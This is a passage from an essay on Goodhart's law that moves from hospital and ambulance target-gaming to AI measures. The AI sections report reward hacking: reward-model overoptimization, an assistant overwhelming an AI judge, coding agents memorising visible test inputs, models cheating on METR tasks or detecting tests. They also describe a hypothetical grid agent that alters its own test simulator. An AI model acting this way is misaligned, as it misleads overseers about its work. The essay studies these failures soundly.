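With one option there is no selection, so the strength is zero. For *n* = 10 it is 2.303 − 0.9, or about 1.40 nats. For *n* = 100 it is 4.605 − 0.99, or about 3.62 nats. Going from 10 options to 100 adds only about 2.2 nats, and it takes about 60,000 options to reach 10 nats.

A modest increase in selection pressure can still expose a flaw in a measure. Suppose 1% of options are frauds that outscore every honest option. The highest-scoring of ten options drawn at random is a fraud about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is a fraud about 63% of the time. A measure that looks sound when people choose among ten options may therefore fail when they choose among 100.

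The formula is only a loose analogy for institutions, mainly because it assumes random draws from a fixed set of options. A health ministry compares a few plans that its experts have already screened, and it can invent new ones. A manager who knows how to falsify a register doesn't need to search, and the threat of being fired makes falsifying it more tempting without changing *n*.

Organizations also copy one another. If 150 hospitals each try ten ideas and all adopt the best, their search is somewhat like choosing among 1,500 options, or 6.3 nats, though many of the ideas will be duplicates. The formula helps explain why the number of options matters, but nobody can use it to calculate how many nats of pressure a hospital manager faces.

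### Waiting times in England

The English targets for hospital waiting times are a better test than child mortality, because they were backed by strong sanctions that Scotland did not adopt. From March 2001, no patient in England was supposed to wait more than 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment. The government reduced the limit to six months by the end of 2005 and to 18 weeks in 2008, as the Office of Health Economics recounts in *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Hospitals that did well gained more freedom, and managers of those that did badly could be fired. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999, but it did not publish each hospital's waiting times or punish managers for long waits.

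*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004, using records of treated patients. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. English hospitals also treated 11% more non-emergency patients than the Scottish trend implied, without discharging them sooner or admitting fewer emergencies. Overall deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, as did deaths after heart attacks.

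The regression results imply that about 34 of the 55 days came from longer waits in Scotland and about 21 from shorter waits in England. England had also started with a wait 105 days longer at that point in the distribution, so it had more room to improve. Propper and colleagues suggest that waits would have grown in England too without the targets, since they also grew in Wales and Northern Ireland. That is a reasonable argument about what the targets achieved, but the relevant figure here is the 21-day fall, because a counterexample requires the measure to have improved.

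In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, the same researchers report that the comparison depends on whether they use published or unpublished data. With either, the targets reduced the share of English patients with long waits relative to Scotland.

As evidence of gaming, Bevan and Hood cite the National Audit Office's finding that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of these cases came to light only after outside pressure. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the full extent of misreporting is unknown.

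Ambulance figures were worse. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them within the eight-minute target, and some records showed a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Suppose crews reach 65% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes and another 10% during the ninth. Recording that 10% as eight minutes is enough to meet the 75% target.

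This trick can't explain all of the improvement. Before star ratings, some trusts reached only 40% of these emergencies in time, and by 2002–03 even the worst reported almost 70%. But the share of emergency calls that trusts classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which left room for much larger distortions.

Patient surveys provide a check on the official figures for the four-hour target in emergency departments. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients said they had. The survey figure had risen eight points from 69% two years earlier, while the official figure had risen about 19 points since 2002. The periods don't match exactly and patients may misremember their waits, but the comparison suggests that a little under half of the reported gain was real.

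Propper's results and Bevan and Hood's are compatible, because a count of trusts where somebody cheated doesn't measure how much the cheating changed the average patient's wait. Propper and colleagues also found signs of list manipulation. Hospitals could stop the clock by suspending patients who were supposedly not ready for treatment, or remove patients from the list altogether. Both became more common at hospitals under more pressure from the target. Compared with a hospital at the 10th percentile of pressure, one at the 90th treated up to 400 more patients a quarter, removed about 180 more and suspended about 70 more.

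Suspensions can't explain the shorter waits that Propper and colleagues found, because they counted the whole time from the decision to admit a patient until the admission. Removals could explain some of the fall, since patients who were never treated would not appear in their data. They suspect that the extra removals and suspensions either reflected better list management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledge that some removed patients may never have had hospital treatment, and the death rates they report cover only patients who did.

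English hospital waits therefore pass the first three tests for a counterexample reasonably well, and the pressure to shorten them was much stronger than the pressure governments faced over child mortality. Whether they pass the fourth test depends partly on what happened to the patients whom hospitals removed from their lists.

### Stating the pressure in advance

A defender of Goodhart's law could reply that even English managers weren't under enough pressure. If defenders can say this after every success, no evidence could count against the law. To avoid that, they need to say before they see the results how much pressure should make a measure fail.

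Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on a hospital as the share of patients on its list at the start of each quarter who would exceed the target unless treated within three months. The average share was close to zero in early 2001 and over 20% by early 2006, when it reached about 40% at the most pressured tenth of hospitals. The researchers found no significant relationship between pressure and any of the death rates they examined, although a critic in 2001 could have predicted that more patients would die as pressure grew. Removals and suspensions did increase, which a critic could also have predicted.

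Critics can also specify which tricks they expect, as Manheim advises designers of measures to do. Many expected English hospitals to let patients wait until just before the limit, but Propper and colleagues found no build-up of patients at that point. Others feared that urgent patients would wait longer while hospitals treated those close to the limit. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the targets, so this is weak evidence either way.

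For measures without a waiting list, a critic could set a threshold using the four features of pressure. For example, a measure might count as heavily pressured if managers can lose their jobs over it, at least 100 organizations face it for five years, and each has several easy ways to fake an improvement. English hospital waits meet this threshold, but completion rates for Ontario's checklists do not.

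The threshold for how much pressure is enough has to apply to failures as well as successes. If English hospital waits don't count because the pressure was too low, then Ontario's checklists can't be evidence that high pressure makes measures fail. Critics could set the threshold above any pressure ever applied, but then no past failure would support their claim either.

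## Measures used to train and score AI systems

AI researchers can often calculate how many nats of optimization pressure their own systems face, which nobody can do for the pressure an English hospital manager faced. They can also apply far more pressure, because a computer can generate and score thousands of options in minutes.

Developers use three main kinds of proxy. A *reward model* is an AI model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. An *automatic check* is a program that marks answers right or wrong, such as a set of software tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks for comparing models. Developers mostly use reward models and automatic checks to guide training and benchmarks to evaluate finished models, though they may also use benchmarks to choose between versions. A system can score highly on any of these proxies in a way its designers did not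 intend, which is called *reward hacking*.

### A stand-in for human approval

OpenAI wants its models to give helpful and accurate answers, but having people check each one carefully is expensive. It therefore collects a limited number of human judgements and trains a reward model to predict the rest.

To find out what happens when developers optimize such a prediction too hard, researchers need to know how good every answer really is. Asking people would have cost too much for Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so they used an artificial truth:

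1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its scores as correct. They called it the "gold" model.
2. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers with the better one.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. These were the proxies.
4. They optimized answers against each proxy, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts a model towards answers that score well.
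5. They measured the gold score of the answers that resulted.

As they optimized harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the pressure in nats. The gain in the gold score was close to

*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* selection

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here *α* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *β* how quickly that benefit shrinks as optimization continues. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2 for best-of-*n* selection, the gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at 25 nats, which would require about 200 billion answers.

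Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is unusually good evidence, because most accounts of Goodhart's law explain a failure only after it has happened. Larger proxies and more labels made the fall less severe, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels did little better than guessing. The researchers were surprised that using a larger model to write the answers did not make the peak come earlier.

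Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the gain without reversing it, as in the earlier exam example. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would give longer answers higher scores, and strong optimization would then produce answers that are far too long. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of it.

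The main limitation is that the gold model is not a person. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model can predict their preferences perfectly and still score the wrong answer higher. The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the labels, so it would miss any difference between the labels and what people need.

Optimizing against a reward model can still be very useful up to the point where it starts to harm the true objective. In one OpenAI project, using a reward model to choose the best of just four answers made people like the results significantly more. In tasks such as summarizing text, OpenAI could typically apply about 10 nats of optimization through reinforcement learning before reaching that point.

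### What later experiments changed

Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. That study used another AI model's judgement of which answer was better as the "truth". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

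One remedy is to collect new labels on the optimized answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a given amount of reinforcement learning into *k* such rounds raises the final gold score by *βd* log *k*, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds on small models, again with an artificial gold score. Over-optimization shrank, most when retraining included the labels from every earlier round, but the improvements diminished after the third round and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. The experiment is a small-scale version of the repairs that Christiano expects to work for a while, but it doesn't test his claim that they eventually stop working, because the gold model always supplied correct new labels.

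The most useful recent result concerns how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking the best of many normally distributed options using a limited number of comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the pressure in nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

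√(min(log *M*, *K*))

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. If *K* is well below log *M*, developers are wasting information, and if it is well above, further optimization mostly selects for the proxy's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons raise log *M* by only 2.3, which supports a choice among about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain across most of their experiments, including some with a third of the labels randomly flipped. For the smallest proxy, though, the data could not distinguish √(log *M*) from log *M*. In the simplest form of the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. They haven't yet tested the formula with human preferences.

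### When a program marks the answers

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning comes from training with automatic checks, according to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). In mathematics, for instance, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one. This avoids the need to predict human approval, but the check may cover only part of the goal.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model has to work out a general rule from examples, such as that trains with a red carriage go east. A model could instead list the eastbound trains, and a simple check would accept the list. A second check renamed the objects in each puzzle without changing the relations between them, so that a rule would still work but a list would fail. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with each check, and only the one trained with the simple check learned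 shortcuts like listing.

Some automatic checks also contain an AI judge, which a system can confuse. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, reports that an assistant in training began putting strings of increasingly complex code in its answers. The code overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong answers. Adding a check on their style stopped this. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for such weaknesses before training by feeding the checker many unusual answers to see which wrong ones it accepts.

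Training a model with faulty tests does not always do much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of the same small model on 250 short programming tasks. Half the runs rewarded programs that passed the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other half used about a hundred stricter tests per task. The original tests accepted many programs that the stricter ones rejected, which inflated the reward by about 8 percentage points. But on new tasks, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower than those trained with the stricter ones, and Zhang could rule out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

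About 48% of the 2,821 programs that had wrongly earned a reward contained real mistakes. But their share did not grow during training, and the model had made the same kinds of mistake before it, so training had apparently not taught the model to exploit the tests. The original tests were inaccurate, but there was little sign that they became less accurate during training. Zhang chose the main comparisons before collecting the data and found similar results with two other models, though all three models were small and the training was short.

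On longer tasks, the test scores that AI coding agents can see are a much worse guide to whether their programs work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 projects, ranging from a small data-reading program to an entire operating system. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, as often as they liked. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. All the models eventually passed nearly all the visible tests but scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap was 43 to 48 points. If its programs began with scores near zero on both sets, a little over half of the improvement on the visible tests was real, a share similar to that for vaccination coverage under Gavi's payments.

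The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure. An agent may try and fail to make a database's features work together. Other cases were clearly gaming. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the inputs of the visible tests instead of translating code. The gap is a good measure of drift, but it does not show how much of that drift came from gaming.

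### Benchmarks that no longer measured ability

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from real problems in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and tests check whether it works. AI companies competed for high scores on it, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it no longer considered the scores a good measure of coding ability.

OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. A model that remembered the original repair could pass a task that a skilled programmer would fail with a different but correct repair. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming.

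Tests can also be too lenient. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified and another collection of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong repair. Errors from lenient and strict tests do not simply cancel out, because lenient tests help models that write plausible but wrong code, while strict tests hurt models that solve a problem in an unusual way. Later in 2026 OpenAI reported scoring problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, so replacing the benchmark did not fully solve the problem either.

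Cheating makes some scores almost impossible to interpret. METR, a research organization, estimates an AI model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours under another counting method. Neither failure nor success is clearly the right label, because the model might or might not have been able to do those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

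### Proteins, weather and proofs

The best AI counterexamples come from fields where somebody else controls the right answer, or where a wrong answer can't pass.

*Protein structure* is the three-dimensional shape a protein folds into. Knowing this shape helps biologists understand what the protein does. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested predictions of these shapes every two years. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequence of each protein's building blocks, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

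The main score is the share of a protein's building blocks that are predicted to lie close to their correct positions, averaged over four definitions of "close". If 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of them meet the four definitions, the score is about 84 out of 100. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from the AI company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4, which is close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. Teams had strong reasons to want a high score, but they could get one only by predicting the shapes well.

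The score does not cover everything biologists want. Many proteins change shape as they work, and an accurate picture of one shape does not show whether a drug will bind to the protein or help a patient. The contest also can't include proteins that no laboratory has measured.

Weather forecasts face a similar test every day, because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures, such as temperature at a given height several days ahead. Google DeepMind tested it on past years excluded from its training. Live forecasts are a stricter test, because nobody can adjust a model to fit weather that hasn't happened yet. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since 2025.

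But even an honest record of the weather can reward the wrong forecast. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. A common score adds up the squared errors:

| Forecast | Error if the storm hits town A | Error if it hits town B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm in A, none in B | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 20 mm in each | 800 | 800 | 800 |

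AI models trained to reduce squared error tend to blur storms, so a forecast can score better than another without ever predicting heavy rain. Forecasters can limit the problem by predicting probabilities and checking extreme weather separately. The average score may still be a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare disasters, because there are so few of them to check.

Formal proofs can be checked almost perfectly. In Lean, a computer language for mathematics, a small program verifies every step of a proof. An AI system can try millions of proofs without increasing the risk that a false one passes, unless the checker has a bug or the system adds an assumption that nobody notices. Software tests cover only a limited number of cases, so a longer search is more likely to find a program that passes them but fails in other cases.

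The check shows only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one people intended. For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a true one. When DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people had first translated the problems by hand. Lean also does not measure whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can learn from its proof.

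### Applying the conditions to AI

The explanations proposed for the older successes lead to four questions about each AI measure:

| Measure | Can the system change the record? | Can it recognize the test? | Is there an independent check? | How many options can it score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | It can learn to exploit the model's errors | Training uses the score directly | Human ratings, but they are costly | Thousands of answers, or many training steps |
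| Visible software tests | Sometimes, if it can edit them | Yes | Hidden tests | As many as the budget allows |
| Public benchmark | Usually not | Often, and it may remember answers | Audits and new tasks | Few per task, but developers compare many versions |
| Protein contest | No | Yes, but the answers are secret | Laboratory measurements | None before the deadline |
| Live weather forecasts | No | It makes no difference | Instruments that others run | None before the weather arrives |
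| Formal proofs | Not if people control the checker and the statement | Yes, but it hardly matters | People can check the translation | Millions |

A forecast can't change whether it rains, but a coding agent with access to its own tests may be able to rewrite them to raise its score. New York's precinct commanders had a similar advantage with robbery figures, which their own officers recorded. Whether an agent has this advantage depends partly on how people set up the task. If they keep the tests where the agent can't edit them, it can't raise its score by rewriting them.

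Some AI models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so good behavior in a test may not continue in ordinary use. This matters little for a contest in predicting protein shapes, because detecting the contest does not help a system predict a shape.

Hidden tests exposed the gap in SpecBench. But if developers keep choosing the version that does best on them, the hidden tests gradually become another target. Weather forecasting avoids this problem because each day's weather is a new test.

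The important factor is how many options a system can score before it has to commit to one. A team predicting protein structures may compare millions of possible shapes on its own computers, but it can't find out which one the assessors would prefer. With a reward model, every extra attempt is another chance to find one of the model's mistakes. A huge search is safe if the check accepts almost nothing false, as with formal proofs.

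Who controls the record and how good the check is therefore seem to matter more than the amount of search. However, this comparison covers only six measures, and the three successes concern questions with unusually clear answers. Helpful advice is harder to check than a weather forecast because, even if people later say whether the advice worked, they may never find out how another choice would have turned out.

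### Keeping a rough proxy useful

If no check is good enough, designers can instead limit how hard a system optimizes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem called "Goldilocks' Law", which shows that a suitable limit can keep an imperfect measure useful. The theorem starts from the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. The system then favours plans with a high proxy score, but is penalized for moving away from an equal chance of choosing each starting plan. A number λ sets the strength of the optimization, and when λ is zero, the system picks among the starting plans at random.

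An invented example shows why a moderate λ can help. Suppose there are 1,000 starting plans, which nobody can tell apart in advance:

- 499 good plans have a true value of 0.8 and a proxy score of 1.
- 500 mediocre plans have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.
- One disastrous plan has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 3.

The best trade-off between score and penalty is to choose each plan with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its proxy score:

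| λ | Chance of the disastrous plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 97.8% | −0.96 |

The proxy scores 999 of the 1,000 plans accurately, so a little optimization helps, but strong optimization selects the one plan whose score is far too high.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, no matter how little information designers can give about what they value, some proxy based on that information and some positive λ will do better on average than using no information. The proof assumes finitely many plans and outcomes, and that some starting plans are sometimes truly better than others.

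The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that a particular rough proxy is suitable. It also doesn't show how to find the right λ, and the improvement could be tiny. The system in the theorem still knows its environment perfectly and is restricted only in how far it departs from the starting plans, so the limit is not quite a limit on intelligence. Developers try to do something similar by keeping a model close to an earlier version or by ending its training early. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing distance from the earlier version had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

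The hardest part of using these measures is knowing when to stop optimizing them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance at what point a measure will stop tracking its goal, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. The experiments on reward models weaken the claim that this point is always unpredictable, since a curve fitted to results from light optimization correctly predicted the results of heavier optimization. But fitting that curve required a gold score, which developers who have only the proxy lack, and even a good sample of human ratings may miss rare disasters.

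Developers of a chatbot can keep asking people to rate its answers and go back to an earlier version if the ratings fall. This safeguard is reasonable when a bad answer does little damage, but it would be much less adequate in an example from Marklund and colleagues, where an AI agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and also alters the simulator used to test its work. Recorded outages would fall and the tests would still pass, so the first clear sign of trouble might be a catastrophic blackout.

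## Social measures pursued with AI

The AI agent that causes a blackout is hypothetical, but companies already use AI to improve measures they care about. The best evidence comes from software development, where almost every step leaves a record.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

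Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and attributed an increase of about 46% by the end of the period to AI. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI. Two alternative methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance.

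The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Each developer's output rose when that developer began using AI and kept rising with use, whereas pressure alone should have raised output soon after the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence against gaming, though He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

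The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But engineers can undo only the mistakes they notice, and they were looking less closely:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were about 310, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase. The measure therefore passes the second test for a counterexample, but it is unclear whether it passes the third, because the company relied less on its main independent check while the measure improved.

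Human review has also weakened in some other places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may come from a few prolific people. However, among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

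*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### More code, but no more use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards the user. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone:

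| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. Suppose that output depends equally on AI-assisted coding, *A*, and human work, *H*, both of which start at 1:

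output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 corresponds to their estimate that the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which means more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited coding would increase it by only 26%. Raising *A* to 2.8 and doubling human work would bring output to about 2.3 times its original level. Their own model has several such stages, and the equal weights here are invented.

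Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, so they can't show whether the firm in He's study gained anything useful.

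The gap between how much code is written and how much software is used could have opened even if no one had set a target for code. AI made writing code much easier than the other steps in building software, so the amount of code became a worse guide to finished work. A manager who compared this year's commits with those of 2022 would overestimate progress even if every engineer were honest. In September 2026, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a search found 16.46 million public commits credited to AI tools, 19.8 times as many as a year earlier. The paper cautions that its measures of public activity don't establish how much more usable software people produced.

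Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Readers could still be better off if the extra books include some good ones.

### Clicks and satisfaction

Social media companies have long used AI to pursue measures such as clicks. A company can train a system to choose posts that people will click on, but people also click on things they later wish they had skipped. The company can't tell from the number of clicks how often this happens.

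A randomized experiment could test whether clicks track what users value. Suppose a company gives half its users a feed ranked by predicted clicks and the other half a feed ranked by what users say is worth their time. After three months, the first group clicks 20% more, but the second is more satisfied and more likely to keep its feed when given the choice. Clicks would then be a poor proxy for what users value, at least for comparing these two feeds.

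Replacing clicks with satisfaction scores would not end the problem, since reported satisfaction is also one of Christiano's easily measured goals. If the company trained its system on the survey answers, the system might learn to show cheerful posts just before the survey. Researchers would then need another check, such as users' health or friendships a year later, but these change slowly and have many other causes.

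### The case against worrying

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted on the forum LessWrong at the end of the 2010s, questions whether Christiano's slow failure is likely enough to worry about. Its pseudonymous author, Grue_Slinky, makes three objections. The first is based on a story about George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to certain problems with many constraints.

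Dantzig used linear programming to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself. Grue_Slinky thinks people usually treat powerful new methods this way, trying them on everything and then dropping them where they turn out to solve the wrong problem.

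The strongest reply is that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and its recommendation of 500 gallons of vinegar was obviously wrong even without a second measurement. An AI system that acts on its own could make subtler mistakes and carry them out before anyone checked. History partly supports both views. Regulators eventually replaced Europe's laboratory test for cars, but by then the gap between official and real emissions had been growing for about fifteen years.

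Grue_Slinky also saw no evidence that the slow failure had begun, although machine learning was already in wide use. The software studies, which came later, support Christiano's premise that AI widens the advantage of measurable goals, because lines of code grew far more than releases. They don't show that anyone was worse off, or that managers who wanted to correct the problem were unable to.

The remaining objection is that machine learning also needs a lot of data and struggles with cause and effect, so it is unclear why its need for measurable goals in particular should shape society. Defenders can answer that better AI should overcome its other limitations, while even a system that understands the world perfectly might pursue the wrong goal. But AI can also make some goals easier to measure, because a reward model turns human judgements into a score. How much this helps depends on how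 good the judgements are.

The older cases are mixed evidence that measurable goals crowd out unmeasured ones. England's target for new eye patients had that effect in Bristol. But deaths among older children fell substantially while the Millennium goal counted only deaths under age five.

Clarke offers two historical analogies to support the claim that correction eventually fails. Farming arguably made people's lives worse, but it was more productive, and people lost the skills to go back to hunting and gathering. In New Zealand, each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British at first left Māori better off, but they later lost much of their control over their future. These examples show that competition and dependence can make a change hard to reverse, but they are weak evidence about proxies because neither society was trying to improve a number.

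### Whether repairs can keep up

In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a long period of drift would be unstable. People who had fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo things like Facebook's maximization of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose almost all control.

Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that people would notice the problem in time. He imagined developers training AI to act in ways that produce videos people rate as acceptable. He thought those videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and that the facts needed to recognize the deeper problem would be too complicated for people to understand. Both arguments are conjecture. Shulman's is stronger if people can check an AI system's proposed repair more easily than they could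 have devised it, as they can with a formal proof, and weaker if judging the repair requires the same understanding that people lack.

A simple model separates speed from understanding. Let *g* be the number of points by which the gap between a measure and its goal grows each year, *T* the number of years between repairs, and *r* the share of the gap that each repair removes. The gap stops getting worse from one repair to the next when each repair removes as much as has built up since the last one. Just before a repair, it is then

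*gT* / *r*

Europe's new car test reduced the gap from 30% to about 8%, so *r* was roughly 0.75. With that value, a gap that grows by 2 points a year and is repaired every ten years would peak at about 27 points. If AI made the gap grow ten times as fast, yearly repairs would keep the peak the same. But if people understood the systems less well and each repair removed only a quarter of the gap, the peak would rise to 80 points. Shulman in effect expects AI to shorten *T* and raise *r*, while Christiano expects *r* eventually to fall towards zero.

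Even a large gap would not make the loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone doesn't show that people are permanently disempowered, because they may keep the right to decide, the option to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The software company had handed much of its code review to AI, but it could presumably still hire reviewers. The company's case would support Christiano's final premise only if it tried to rehire reviewers and failed.

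### Auditors and forgers

AI could make independent checks much cheaper. In code review, an automated reviewer can already look at every pull request, though it can still miss the important mistakes. A police department might have AI compare every crime report with its classification. This would help catch burglaries recorded as larcenies, but not robberies that officers never wrote down.

Clarke worried that AI would make tampering harder to catch. People who altered CompStat figures risked exposure because colleagues could understand what they were doing, but machine-learning systems are hard to interpret. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers need not make an institution harder to understand. He accepted that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would. Clarke agreed that the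 slow failure looked closer to replacing individuals, though neither offered data.

AI could also make records easier to falsify. Child mortality figures are hard to fake partly because an official would have to alter thousands of birth histories and keep them consistent with earlier surveys. A language model might do that in an afternoon. But it couldn't change what the mothers remember, so an outside team could still expose the fraud by revisiting a random sample of households. Checks that depend on people or physical objects, such as plane wreckage or sewage samples, should remain more reliable than checks that only compare files.

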